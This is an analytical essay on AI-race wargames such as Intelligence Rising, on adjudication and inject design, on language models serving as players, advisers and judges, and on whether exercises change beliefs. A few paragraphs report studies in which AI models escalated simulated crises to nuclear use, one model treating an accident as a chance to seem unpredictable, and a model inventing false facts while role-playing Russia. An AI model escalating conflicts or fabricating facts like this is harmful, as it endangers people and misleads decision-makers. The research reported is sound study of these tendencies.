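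Players seldom chose to act early, although they could have. Some government players were still working on misinformation and data rules while companies pursued mass automation or the final level of the tree. This finding may depend on the limit of two actions. In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree" based on newer research into governing advanced AI, but they left the games that used it out of their analysis. Comparing games with and without the policy tree could help show whether government players react late because they lack ideas or because they lack actions.

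The scoring is a large part of why teams race. Soft, hard and cyber power all count towards victory, and the facilitators call the game "implicitly" zero-sum, meaning that one team's gain tends to be another's loss. Safety research also comes out of the same allocation as research into more capable AI, so a team that invests in safety slows itself down. Real companies face a version of this trade-off, but some safety work also makes a product more reliable and easier to sell. Teams would probably race less if the game gave safety research a commercial payoff.

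The final safety roll makes a close race look especially dangerous. Several teams often reach the top level on the last turn. Each rolls separately, and the story ends badly if any of their systems is unsafe. Suppose, hypothetically, that each system has a 70 per cent chance of being safe. The chance of a good ending is then 70 per cent if one team deploys, 49 per cent if two do, and 34 per cent if three do. Multiplying the chances is right if a single unsafe system is enough for a catastrophe. But if safe systems could contain an unsafe one, as Buterin's criticism of AI 2027 suggests, a world with several systems might be safer. The designers built the first assumption into the rule, so the games can't provide evidence about which is right.

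Theft is one of the most common events in the game, and the rules make it attractive. Teams can build up cyber power in secret, and a stolen model changes the race immediately. Even when a company and its government pool their defences, an unlucky roll can defeat them. The facilitators noticed that, surprisingly often, one bloc led in cyber power late in the game while the other led in research, which makes theft the obvious move for the first bloc. The designers could test how much the immediate effect of theft matters by making a thief spend one turn getting the stolen model to work.

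In the few games where parties agree to slow AI development or pursue it jointly, the facilitator may secretly ask each party whether it complies or cheats, and usually at least one cheats. But even if each of four parties had only a one-in-four chance of cheating, at least one would cheat in about two games out of three. Asking the question may also tempt a player who had not considered cheating.

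Nationalisation avoids this problem because it puts a company and its government under one command. The facilitators observe that complete nationalisation is acceptable in China but not in the West, which often gives China an advantage. Part of that advantage comes from the dice rolls that represent American opposition. Those rolls may be realistic, but they build the difference between the two countries into the game, so the players did not discover it.

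The national blocs are more plausibly a finding. The facilitators introduced the Chinese government and the Chinese company as separate teams and never told them to cooperate. The rules allowed the two teams to stay apart, but their players spent most turns around the same table. The Western players' ideas about China probably explain some of this, and the blocs might be looser if the game had a third country to side with.

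The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it and wrote up the results, and they describe themselves as "both explicitly and implicitly pushing narratives in particular directions". New facilitators come through their professional networks. A fourth author, who had not run any of the games, led the session in which the three compared their lessons. But they had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the evidence comes from memory, supplemented by reports they had written for some clients. They had also exchanged lessons between games, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be.

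### One point on the die

A judge can change the result of a game through rulings that look minor. In an invented version of the stolen-model game, the Americans have to find the servers holding the copy, break in, and delete it before the buyer can move it. Each step succeeds on a roll of 4 or more on a six-sided die, a one-in-two chance, so all three succeed one time in eight.

If the judge likes the plan and adds one point to each roll, a 3 is enough. Each step then succeeds two times in three, and the whole operation about 30 per cent of the time. A sceptical judge who subtracts a point from each roll cuts the chance to less than 4 per cent. Neither ruling would seem outrageous to the players, but the operation succeeds eight times as often under the friendly judge.

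The number of rolls also affects the odds. If a judge treats a strike as a single action that needs a roll of 4 or more on a six-sided die, it has a 50 per cent chance of success. If the strike is divided into three steps that each need the same roll, the chance falls to one in eight. An after-action report that the strike failed in seven games out of eight would then mostly reflect the decision to divide it into three steps.

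Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, measured how much rulings depend on the adjudicator. Epstein belongs to the Long Game Project, and the test used nine games from the project's exercise about the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. A script supplied the players' 378 moves. For each move, a player claims odds of success, an adjudicator turns the claim into a target number, and the roll of a 20-sided die decides whether the move succeeds. Epstein kept the moves and die rolls fixed and changed only the adjudicator. Depending on the version, the target came from the rulebook alone, an AI judge that adjusted the rulebook's number, an AI judge that chose the number freely, or the median of four AI judges' numbers.

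In one case the player claimed a 60 per cent chance of success and the die showed 10. The rulebook set a target of 9 and added 2 to the roll, so the move succeeded. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, ruling freely, set a target of 12 and added nothing, so the move failed on the same roll.

When an AI judged the same moves twice, it changed 3 to 6 per cent of the outcomes if it started from the rulebook's number and 14 to 16 per cent if it ruled freely. Swapping Gemini and Anthropic's Opus 5 changed only about 3 percentage points more of the outcomes than a repeat run did, and nine games are too few to be sure of that difference. A designer who wants consistent rulings should therefore consider the method of judging before the choice of AI.

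The panel passed 279 moves, compared with 271 under the rulebook, but it reversed 40 results, turning 24 failures into passes and 16 passes into failures. Comparing only the overall success rates would miss most of these changes. Individual rulings can decide what an exercise concludes. The Long Game Project had published four findings from this exercise, and one of them depended on just 15 rulings. That finding appeared at a different rate under most of the AI judges and in every repeat run.

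Consistent rulings aren't necessarily right. The rulebook produces the same ruling every time, but it gave moves an average chance of success of about 74 per cent, when the players had claimed about 59. One reason is that players gain points for listing more advantages than drawbacks. Epstein's test also covered only individual rulings, whereas in live play a reversed result changes what everybody does next. It involved no human judges, so it can't show whether Intelligence Rising's facilitators would have agreed with one another more often than the AIs did.

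Organisers still have good reasons to give judges freedom. Many Prussian umpires had abandoned their tables by the 1870s because the rules were too slow for real operations. Games with strict rules and laborious adjudication also produced mixed results in classrooms at the US Army War College, according to War Room (2026), the college's online journal. In the 2026 academic year, a few seminars there tried a simpler exercise in which language models sped up the judging.

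Epstein takes a method from the game designer Mouat that limits any one judge's influence without a long rulebook. Everyone estimates the odds alone, then they reveal their estimates together, and the median becomes the chance of success. With this method, an enthusiastic general in the stolen-model game could add a point in private, but the others would have to agree before it affected the roll.

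### Injects that close off options

An organiser can also settle a matter without dice, by announcing an event, known as an inject. The European exercises that Shamir and colleagues ran with German, Dutch and French officials show how many options a single inject can take away from players. The officials played cabinet members facing a crisis over FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that criminals were using for large-scale cyberattacks. Their own government had publicly backed and funded its developer. This was embarrassing, but it gave them a company to deal with. They could demand information from it or restrict access to the model.

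The second turn introduced a competitor with the same abilities and few safeguards. Its developer had released the weights, so anyone could run it without a company's permission. Shamir and colleagues explain that this eliminated the leverage governments had in the first turn. A cabinet that had forced FlowGPT's developer to add safeguards would now face much the same problem as one that had done nothing. Cabinets could still protect hospitals and power grids, warn the public and call allies, so these measures were likely to look better in the discussion afterwards.

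Some of the priorities that participants named were close to the briefing. They wanted an independent ability to evaluate AI, and the scenario had given governments no trustworthy way to assess the model. They also wanted international arrangements that can start quickly, because negotiations were too slow during the crisis, but the game's two turns left little room for diplomacy. Their request for agreed thresholds owed more to the players themselves, who spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, a question another cabinet might have settled quickly.

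The inject is reasonable, because a government may well lose its influence over a technology in this way, and a response plan that depends on one cooperative company should be tested hard. But the exercise can't show that influence over developers is worthless, because the organisers took it away before its effects could appear. They could have asked each cabinet to write down what it expected its first-turn measures to achieve before announcing the competitor. Or they could have left the competitor out of some sessions, although with only three sessions in three countries, any difference might have come from the country.

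### Language models as writers, advisers and players

Unlike a script prepared a month earlier, a language model can write injects that respond to what the players have just done. Snow Globe, the software Hogan and Brennen used for their doves and hawks, can do this, and it can also play characters, advise human players and judge moves. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the CIA has tested it with In-Q-Tel, a non-profit firm that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies.

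Responsive injects give the organiser less control over the story, but the model's tendencies then shape it instead. In testing, a small open model called Mistral 7B often drifted towards diplomatic negotiation even when its assigned character would not have. A larger model, GPT-3.5, did so less. If an organiser runs a crisis with Mistral and every warlike leader ends up negotiating, the choice of model may be the reason.

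Six people played the CIA's first full game in April 2025, with GPT-4o as their adviser. Each chose its personality from six options, including a Pacifist, an Aggressor and a Strategist. Afterwards, three-quarters of survey respondents said their adviser had suggested a course of action they had not considered. This probably means three out of four people, since three-quarters of six is not a whole number. All the respondents agreed that the adviser "seemed accurate". No group played without advisers, so the game offers no evidence that the advice improved anyone's decisions.

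Brennan and colleagues regard language models' tendency to invent plausible details as an advantage in wargames. That is true for a fictional country, but invention does more harm when the countries are real. In November 2025, the National Security Institute at George Mason University had ChatGPT 4.0 play Russia against fifteen military representatives from twelve NATO countries. Wolfe (2026) reports in *Playing the Adversary* that the AI offered Poland better terms for natural gas shipments, though Russia doesn't ship gas to Poland. It also cited a maritime convention to justify a "Scientific Safety Zone", and the Latvian attaché pointed out during play that the convention doesn't provide for one.

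The crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. When Norway tried to inspect it, the AI playing Russia sent armed coast guard ships, complained to the UN Security Council, banned Arctic oil exports and staged film of the incident. The attachés recognised this combination of pressure and deniability from real Russian behaviour, and it divided them over how firmly to respond. Russia experts who reviewed the game found the AI too logical. It never made a nuclear threat, tried a personal message between leaders or lashed out after a humiliation.

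Wolfe attributes much of this caution to the instructions. They included a penalty for escalation, which averaged the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. They gave President Putin's regime the most weight but did not describe his temperament, and they left out Russian military intelligence. If NATO used force, the defence ministry's weight rose by only 0.1. An organiser who concluded from this game that Russia would stay below the threshold of war would be repeating an assumption built into the penalty.

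### Where escalation comes from

Other researchers have reported the opposite behaviour. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three leading models play nuclear crises against each other, and at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024) had earlier described a simulation that scored five off-the-shelf models on how far they escalated.

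Payne's rules explain some of the danger. They included accidents, which made a move more escalatory than the player had intended, and *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports that 86 per cent of matches had at least one. If each turn had, hypothetically, a 10 per cent chance of an accident, about 88 per cent of 20-turn matches would have at least one, whoever was playing. A forum post took its title, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, from the study's results to show how misleading an accurate headline can be. The frequency of accidents in a simulation depends mainly on a probability that the designer chose. The models' responses to accidents are more informative. Their reasoning took accidents into account, and one model's reasoning treated its own accident as an opportunity to appear unpredictable.

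Researchers disagree about what explains the 95 per cent figure. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point to the text models learn from. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. Officials express their doubts in private meetings, which leave much less text for a model to learn from.

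League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that escalation comes from the game itself. The two analysts, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, put AI players in charge of two nuclear powers with a border dispute. At first the players set their own aims, and they avoided war. The analysts then gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players avoided war again. In the third version, the analysts told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the conflict turned nuclear.

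League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and don't claim to have settled the question. Their game also differed from Payne's in letting players propose any move, while Payne's players chose from a menu. Seeing a nuclear strike on a menu reminds players that it is available. To separate the explanations, League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one fixed model and one scenario, covering all four combinations of free or listed moves and chosen or assigned goals.

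The existing evidence suggests that instructions have a large effect. Hogan and Brennen's hawks went to war far more often than their doves, although the same software played both. The George Mason game had an escalation penalty and no nuclear threats, though it was a single game with a different model. Mistral's tendency towards diplomacy also counts against the idea that strategic texts make every model warlike. But training may still determine how a model interprets an instruction, such as whether it responds to "Resolve the dispute on your terms" by bargaining hard or by launching a missile.

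Models can also repeat a familiar story instead of responding to events in the game. In a set of Napoleonic wargames that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened before. A model simulating an AI race has no history to repeat, but it might repeat published scenarios. If it had learned from AI 2027 and the many articles about it, it might send Chinese spies to steal the leading company's model weights in early 2027 because that happens in the scenario. The organiser could then mistake a repetition of one group's scenario for independent confirmation of it.

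Panda and Reddie argue that games in which AI models play every side are evidence about the models and reveal little about human conflict. League and Dawson agree, but add that governments may soon make decisions with AI advice, which would make the advisers' behaviour worth studying for its own sake. Both are right, because they address different questions. A minister who wants to know how a rival government would react to the theft of a model would learn more from people who know that government than from a thousand games between chatbots. But if the minister's staff plan to ask a chatbot the same question during the crisis, they should find out beforehand what it tends to recommend.

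### The case for cheap repeated play

Cost is the best argument for AI players. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, an early case for the idea, estimates that a typical analytical wargame for the American government costs hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars, so a sponsor usually gets one game with one opening. If China starts mobilised and the United States starts unprepared, China wins, and nobody finds out whether a different opening would have changed the result. CSIS argues that with AI players, a designer could try many openings for the cost of one traditional game. One of the essay's three authors worked for Scale AI, which has an interest in selling the technology, but the argument doesn't depend on that company's products.

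Repetition also makes results more precise. If five games out of ten end in war, the underlying rate for that game could easily be between about 20 and 80 per cent. If 200 out of 400 do, it is probably between 45 and 55 per cent. RAND needed many months and hundreds of participants for its 52 runs, while AI players can complete hundreds of runs in hours. But every copy of a model has the same biases, and repetition doesn't correct them. League and Dawson compare repeated runs to weighing a steak a hundred times while the butcher's thumb rests on the scale.

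Running large numbers of automated games can also hide basic faults that people would notice in a small in-person game. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), about a game in which an ally pressures Denmark over Greenland, drew on an archive of 3,615 games. Only 2,185 were confirmed runs of real language models. Another 1,160 appeared to come from a stand-in program that produces artificial output, and 270 were uncertain. The researchers could not confirm any of the 1,043 games in Danish and Chinese, so they based their main conclusions on the English games alone.

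AI players are most useful for testing the rules before people play. Their biases, like those of human players, distort a comparison between two versions of a game less than they distort an estimate of how often something happens in one version. Intelligence Rising's designers could have models play a hundred games with secret moves and a hundred without. If theft became rare once moves were public, that would strongly suggest that the secrecy rule produces much of the theft, although the models might respond to secrecy differently from people. The designers could then run both versions with a few human groups. They could test the limit on policy actions, the safety roll and the pace of the technology tree in the same way, to learn which of the twelve patterns disappear when a single rule changes.

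## What taking part or reading does to people's beliefs

The stolen-model game can change its players' thinking in different ways. Suppose one official arrives thinking there is a 15 per cent chance that a leading AI company will confirm a theft before the end of 2028, and leaves thinking the chance is 40 per cent. A second gives the same estimate as before but can now picture a hospital without its software. A third wants to move money from another programme into model security. An organiser might report that all three changed their minds, but any of these effects can occur without the others. Sponsors presumably also want players' judgement to improve, which is much harder to observe.

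| Effect | What to ask | Comparison that would detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome seems likelier | What is the chance of a confirmed theft by the end of 2028? | Similar people, chosen by lot, who haven't played yet |
| The outcome feels closer | How much would a theft affect your own work and family? | The same, plus people who spend as long on an unrelated story |
| Policy views change | Which programme would you cut to pay for model security? | The same, with a second questionnaire months later |
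| Judgement becomes more accurate | What are the chances of several dozen events with known deadlines? | Scores of players and non-players once the deadlines have passed |

The lottery matters because people who sign up for an AI exercise usually differ from people who don't. Asking the same players before and after avoids that problem, but their answers may rise because they have thought about the subject all day or because they can tell what the host wants to hear.

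The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If no company confirms a theft, the first official's move from 15 to 40 per cent worsens the score from 0.02 to 0.16. If one does, the move improves the score from 0.72 to 0.36. On average, the move improves the score only if the true chance is above 27.5 per cent, halfway between the two estimates. Nobody knows the true chance, and it can't be worked out from one event. An organiser would need forecasts on many questions to tell whether the game had made players more accurate or only more worried.

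### Imagining an outcome

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) describes an experiment with 97 students before the 1976 American presidential election. Some imagined Jimmy Carter winning and others imagined Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory then thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did, although the task gave neither group new information about the candidates. Carter won, so the students who imagined this made better predictions, but only because they happened to be assigned the outcome that occurred.

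In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for the college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season match, but the two groups' predictions of its overall record didn't differ. An AI game might similarly raise players' estimates of how likely a dramatic theft is without changing their view of how well companies protect their models in general, so measuring the game's effect on beliefs takes more than one question.

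Carroll also asked some students to explain the outcome they had imagined, but this made no further difference. That counts against the idea that people are persuaded mainly by working out reasons. Carroll's explanation is that people judge an event more likely when it comes to mind more easily. Later experiments found that repeating the exercise can strengthen the effect, which is a concern for anyone who runs the same crisis scenario every month.

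The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman found a related error among professionals, who might be harder to sway than students. In July 1982 they tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. An invasion and a suspension together can't be likelier than a suspension alone, because relations could also be suspended for other reasons. Yet the average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.47 per cent for the two together and 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone.

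They had found the same pattern among 245 Canadian students that April. One group put the chance of a flood killing more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America at 2.2 per cent. Another group read about an earthquake in California causing such a flood and put the chance of that at 3.1 per cent, although an earthquake is only one possible cause.

The added detail seems to work by supplying a cause. In another test, students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked four crimes by how likely he was to have committed them. When the list included killing an employee, 23 per cent ranked it above drug addiction, but 50 per cent did when the list said he killed the employee to stop him talking to the police. Giving the thief of an AI model a gambling debt may likewise make a scenario seem more likely to readers, even though a more specific story is less likely.

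These experiments compared answers from different groups, so no forecaster gave two contradictory answers. The forecasters' estimates were also below 1 per cent, and a threefold difference at that level doesn't imply that a good story would raise a 20 per cent estimate to 60. Some psychologists argue that part of the error comes from how people interpret the question. Asking people to count cases instead of giving probabilities greatly reduces the error.

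Telling people that a scenario "is not a forecast" may help less than organisers hope. Tversky and Kahneman showed 88 students two arguments about a bet on dice, and 76 per cent accepted the correct one, that adding a condition can't make a sequence likelier. A similar argument worked much less well when the problem was about a person's character. AI scenarios also describe people's characters and motives, so a note on the first page probably won't cancel the effect of the fifty pages that follow.

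### One scenario or several

In 1993 Schoemaker, a specialist in scenario planning, suggested using this weakness to counter overconfidence. People tend to give ranges for uncertain quantities that are too narrow. Because detailed stories seem more likely than they should, several different stories might persuade people to widen their ranges. The business students he tested did give wider ranges for quantities such as profit margins and market share after working with scenarios.

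Another experiment, published by Kuhn and Sniezek in 1996, found the opposite. Psychology students forecast matters such as the world's population and Chicago's murder rate over five decades. Those who had used one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than a control group. Schoemaker had no control group, and his students knew more about their subject, so several differences could explain the conflicting results. In both studies, confidence is not a measure of accuracy. A wider range is more likely to contain the right answer, but it can be too wide to be useful.

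Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, found only three earlier experiments on how scenarios affect managers' judgement, all with students. They ran their own tests at American transport agencies that were planning roads, railways and ports for the next 30 years. The agencies hand-picked the participants, who included company executives, federal and state planners and members of the military.

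A few days before the workshop, each expert said whether the agency should make each investment and how confident they were. The researchers then randomly assigned experts to one of three or four scenarios, balancing the groups by type of employer. Each group spent the morning on its own scenario, and its members divided 100 points among the investments according to how useful each would be in that future. They then answered the original questions again. In the afternoon, everyone saw all the scenarios, heard how the other groups had voted, and answered a third time.

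After a morning working with their scenario, experts were more favourable to investments that did well in it and less favourable to those that did badly. The size of the shift depended on how confident they had been beforehand. The real prospects of the roads and ports had not changed that morning. But the experts' own votes determined which investments counted as useful, so someone who had simply come to like a railway could have raised both its score and their recommendation.

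Seeing all the scenarios didn't make the experts more or less confident overall. At one agency, 55 per cent of 343 judgements changed between the first questionnaire and the last, but the spread of confidence stayed about the same. At a port, almost 70 per cent of 285 judgements changed, while average confidence went from 81.1 to 81.4 per cent. But the share of recommendations in favour of investing fell from 80 to 73 per cent at the agency. Experts who had worked with several scenarios also preferred more flexible ways of making an investment.

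The study had no control group, so we can't tell how many of these changes would have happened anyway. People often answer the same question slightly differently a week later, and the study counted even slight changes in confidence. Each expert also judged many investments, so the 343 judgements came from far fewer people. Still, the study is a useful guide for AI exercises because its participants resembled the officials organisers want to reach, and because it separates the effects of one scenario from those of several.

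Most AI exercises take participants through only one scenario. A RAND session works through one crisis, and a game of Intelligence Rising follows one path. If AI players react as the transport experts did, they will leave more favourable to whatever measures did well in their session. AI 2027 has two endings, but they barely differ on when superintelligence arrives, so on timing it works as a single scenario. CFG's set is better in this respect because it includes a future where progress stalls. An organiser who can run only one game per group could spend the last half hour showing players how the same measures fared in other groups' games.

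### What former players reported

Officials took part in the political-military games that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran from 1958. For *A Survey Study of the M.I.T. Political-Military Gaming Experience*, Barringer and Whaley (1965) tried to reach all 148 people who had played in nine of these games. They heard from 82, including staff of the State and Defense Departments and three people from the CIA. The only player from the president's staff didn't respond.

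Almost two-thirds of those asked described their involvement as intense or extreme, and 57 of the 82 said they had learned something. Barringer and Whaley concluded that the games mostly made players more aware of things they already knew. Professional groups also tended to value games most for their own kind of work. Academics rated them highest for teaching, and State Department staff for planning policy. If players mainly come away with the knowledge and views they already had, a game should change beliefs less than its organisers expect.

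Players can misjudge how much they learned, especially when they are asked up to six years later. MIT was assessing its own programme, everyone surveyed had been interested enough to accept an invitation, and nobody had recorded what the players believed beforehand. Players' opinions about how games affect other people are even weaker evidence than their reports about themselves. More than three-quarters thought that a decision-maker who had played a game would see more options in a similar real crisis.

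Barringer and Whaley tested whether playing narrows a person's view of what could happen, using 14 questions taken from the crises in the games. One was whether a civil war in Angola would set off a chain reaction across Black Africa. They compared the answers of people who had played the relevant crisis with everyone else's and found no significant differences, which they took as evidence that playing doesn't have this effect.

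The evidence is much weaker than they suggested. Only 5 to 14 of the people answering each question had played the relevant game, so the study could have missed even a large effect. The statistical test also used too many degrees of freedom, which made every difference look more likely to be due to chance than it was. All eight players of the Angola game expected the chain reaction that had happened in their game, compared with 55 per cent of the others. Five of the seven players of a Middle East game expected the United States to act alone for Israel while also seeking a settlement through the United Nations, as it had in their game, compared with 23 per cent of the others.

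Chance would produce a gap as large as either of these less than 2% of the time, by an exact calculation. But 14 questions can be expected to produce an occasional fluke, and on two others the players leaned away from what had happened in their game. MIT had also invited many of the players for their expertise on a region, and they may have held these views before the game. The survey therefore can't show whether players remembered their game's result as a prediction.

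### Why a game might persuade more than a story

Perla and McGrady (2011), two analysts from the Center for Naval Analyses, suggest in *Why Wargaming Works* how games could change beliefs. They argue that people briefly believe what they read and then sort fact from fiction, putting less effort into the sorting when they don't have to act on what they read. A player has to act on the fiction, defend decisions to colleagues and face the results. Players also help to make the story, so it is partly their own. Perla and McGrady think this is why games can prepare people for real crises, and why they can teach false lessons just as effectively.

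The laboratory evidence that Perla and McGrady cite is thin. In one experiment, students who had read a suspenseful account of George Washington's election took longer to confirm that he was the first president than students who had read a plain one. The students still knew the answer, and none of them had played a game. Perla and McGrady acknowledge that this doesn't prove much.

Perla and McGrady give Dark Winter, a June 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack on the United States, as an example of a game that taught a false lesson. Its players included former governors and senior public health and security leaders, and former senator Sam Nunn played the president. The designers assumed that each patient would infect ten others, which Perla and McGrady consider far too many. At that rate, a single case leads to 1,000 new cases in the third round of infection, compared with 27 if each patient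 infects three others.

Nunn later told Congress about the players' shock and desperation, and said the game had convinced him the country was unprepared. That may well have been true, but the speed of the epidemic, which made the players desperate, was an assumption of the game. The game did show the players how it felt to run out of options, but they were much less able to judge whether smallpox would spread that fast, and their distress was no evidence that it would.

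### What the makers of Intelligence Rising noticed

The facilitators of Intelligence Rising, a game about advanced AI, have watched hundreds of people play it. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, they report that "big changes in players' beliefs are possible", which had not been obvious to them at the start. Players became willing to discuss radical change through AI that might have seemed too speculative at work. Many became humbler about their plans after other teams wrecked them. Players also came to appreciate the importance of cybersecurity and computing power.

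Several of these lessons match the game's rules. The rules reward theft, for example, so players will naturally conclude that security matters. Players worried mostly about privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms early in a game, and about catastrophe later. But the technology tree leads every team towards more dangerous AI, so players may have been reacting to the story without lastingly changing their views about the real world.

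The facilitators also had no independent standard for what counted as learning. Under the heading of common misconceptions, they discuss players' reluctance to believe that one company could become rich enough to "capture the future", though they allow that the players might be right about how markets work. A facilitator who sees disagreement as a misconception will tend to see agreement as progress, and to think a session went well if players came round to the designers' view.

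The facilitators had the most exposure to the game, since each ran between 15 and 20 sessions. They say this made them much more concerned about a race, particularly about the losing side starting a war. Such attacks recurred in their games, so Carroll's experiments suggest their concern would have grown even if the games contained no information about real governments. AI also advanced enormously between 2020 and 2024, and the facilitators followed it professionally, so no one can separate the games' influence from that of real AI progress.

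The paper describes these observations as impressions formed during and immediately after games. It announces a more rigorous evaluation by Lara Mani and colleagues, based on surveys and interviews with players, but they do not appear to have published it as of December 2026. Until they do, the claim that Intelligence Rising changes beliefs depends on the judgement of people who designed it, and nobody outside the team can check how large the changes were or how long they lasted.

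### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports numbers from a talk, though not from a game. It compares anonymous answers from before and after a public event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

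The researchers asked attendees how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. Attendees chose one of seven probability ranges. Among the 89 people whose answers the researchers could match, the median moved from the 40–60 per cent range to the 60–80 per cent range, or from 50 to 70 per cent if each range counts as its midpoint. This makes the change look bigger than it was, because when a median lies near the edge of a range, a few people crossing that edge can move it by 20 points. The mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 61 per cent of people didn't change their answer.

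The change depended heavily on how much people had heard about the subject before:

| Earlier familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One more person had heard nothing at all. The fall among experts comes from two people, so it is not evidence that the event makes experts less worried. The contrast between newcomers and people who knew the subject well is clearer, but it doesn't show whether the event taught people or merely persuaded them. Newcomers should change their views more if the arguments are good, because they are hearing them for the first time, but they would also do so if the arguments were bad, because they know fewer replies.

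Kestin and Soares found that confidence rose too, especially among people who had known little, and that those who raised their estimates tended to become more confident. They see this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs, and it probably does show that many meant their new answers. But an hour of argument can also make people more confident in a wrong answer, and the survey could not detect whether that had happened.

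The audience had also chosen to attend an evening event about a book with an alarming title. The audience's median estimate was already 50 per cent at the start, compared with 5 per cent among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, though that question didn't assume unimpeded development. There was no control group, such as an audience that heard a sceptic, and no later survey to check whether the change lasted. Soares, the speaker, was also one of the event's two evaluators.

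About 180 people attended and 129 answered the first survey, but the researchers couldn't match 40 of those people to a second response. If all 40 had kept their original view, the mean rise would have been about 4.4 points instead of 6.4. That would still be a rise, but it wouldn't support a claim that the event moved the typical attendee by 20 points. Agreement that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose by less, from 93 to 96 per cent, because it had little room to rise.

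### Feeling closer to a risk

Controlled experiments can show whether making a danger feel personal also changes what people want done about it. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested software that helps people write a story about their own life after some event. The software asks about a person's circumstances, writes an opening that fits them and suggests how to continue whenever the person pauses. They ran two experiments with American adults recruited online, and neither was about the dangers of AI.

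The first experiment randomly assigned 1,007 people to three groups. One group spent about six minutes writing about waiting 14 months for a medical specialist because of cuts to training grants. Another read a story about a girl whom a new therapy had cured of cancer. The third used the same software as the first group to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. The second experiment, with 894 people, had the same structure but was about a cyberattack on satellites.

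| Effect of writing one's own story | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling closer, compared with reading | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Feeling closer, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy support, compared with reading | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy support, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.67 |

The numbers are in standard deviations. At 0.36, the average writer felt closer to the issue than roughly 64 per cent of readers did. The effect on closeness was almost the same in both experiments, but the effect on policy support was large for satellites and small for science funding. People who already knew about science funding hardly changed their policy views. So an organiser who asks players only whether the crisis "felt real" can't assume that they will support a new policy.

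Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected satellites to produce a larger change because the subject divides people less. For the second experiment, they also replaced two policy questions with seven that were more sensitive, which may explain part of the difference. In the science experiment, people who read a story felt closer to the issue than people who had written about celebrities, but they were no more supportive of funding.

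AI risk might resemble either subject. Few people had firm opinions about it a few years ago, which would make it like satellite security. But AI regulation is now a partisan issue in Washington, and officials who work on it have usually taken a position. If familiarity weakens the effect for AI specialists as it did for participants in the science experiment, an exercise could grip them without changing their policies.

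None of these participants had to answer to a minister or a voter. Kertzer found that political elites and ordinary citizens mostly respond alike to experiments, which gives some reason to expect that officials would react similarly. But that is an argument by analogy, and organisers could test officials directly instead.

### Persuaded or better informed

Long debate doesn't always change people's beliefs. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people, about half of them experts on particular dangers and half "superforecasters" with outstanding records on shorter-term questions. They debated for months and could win prizes for persuading others. The two groups heard each other's best arguments but mostly kept their own estimates. At the end, the median AI expert still gave a 3 per cent chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster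 gave 0.38 per cent.

Two differences help reconcile this with the Harvard results. The people who changed their views at Harvard mostly had little or moderate knowledge of the subject, and the tournament had few such people. Tournament participants also heard opposing cases at length, whereas the Harvard audience heard one advocate answer questions. An AI exercise is closer to the Harvard event if a team with a single view runs it for officials who are new to the subject, and closer to the tournament if it brings together experienced officials from rival departments.

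The tournament also included questions whose answers could later be checked. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* notes that every forecast both groups made for AI benchmarks and computing power in 2024 and 2025 was too low. Persuading them to expect faster progress would have made these forecasts more accurate. Intelligence Rising's fast timetable might have done that for its players, but only by luck, since its designers hadn't meant it as a forecast. Accuracy on benchmarks is also weak evidence of who is right about extinction.

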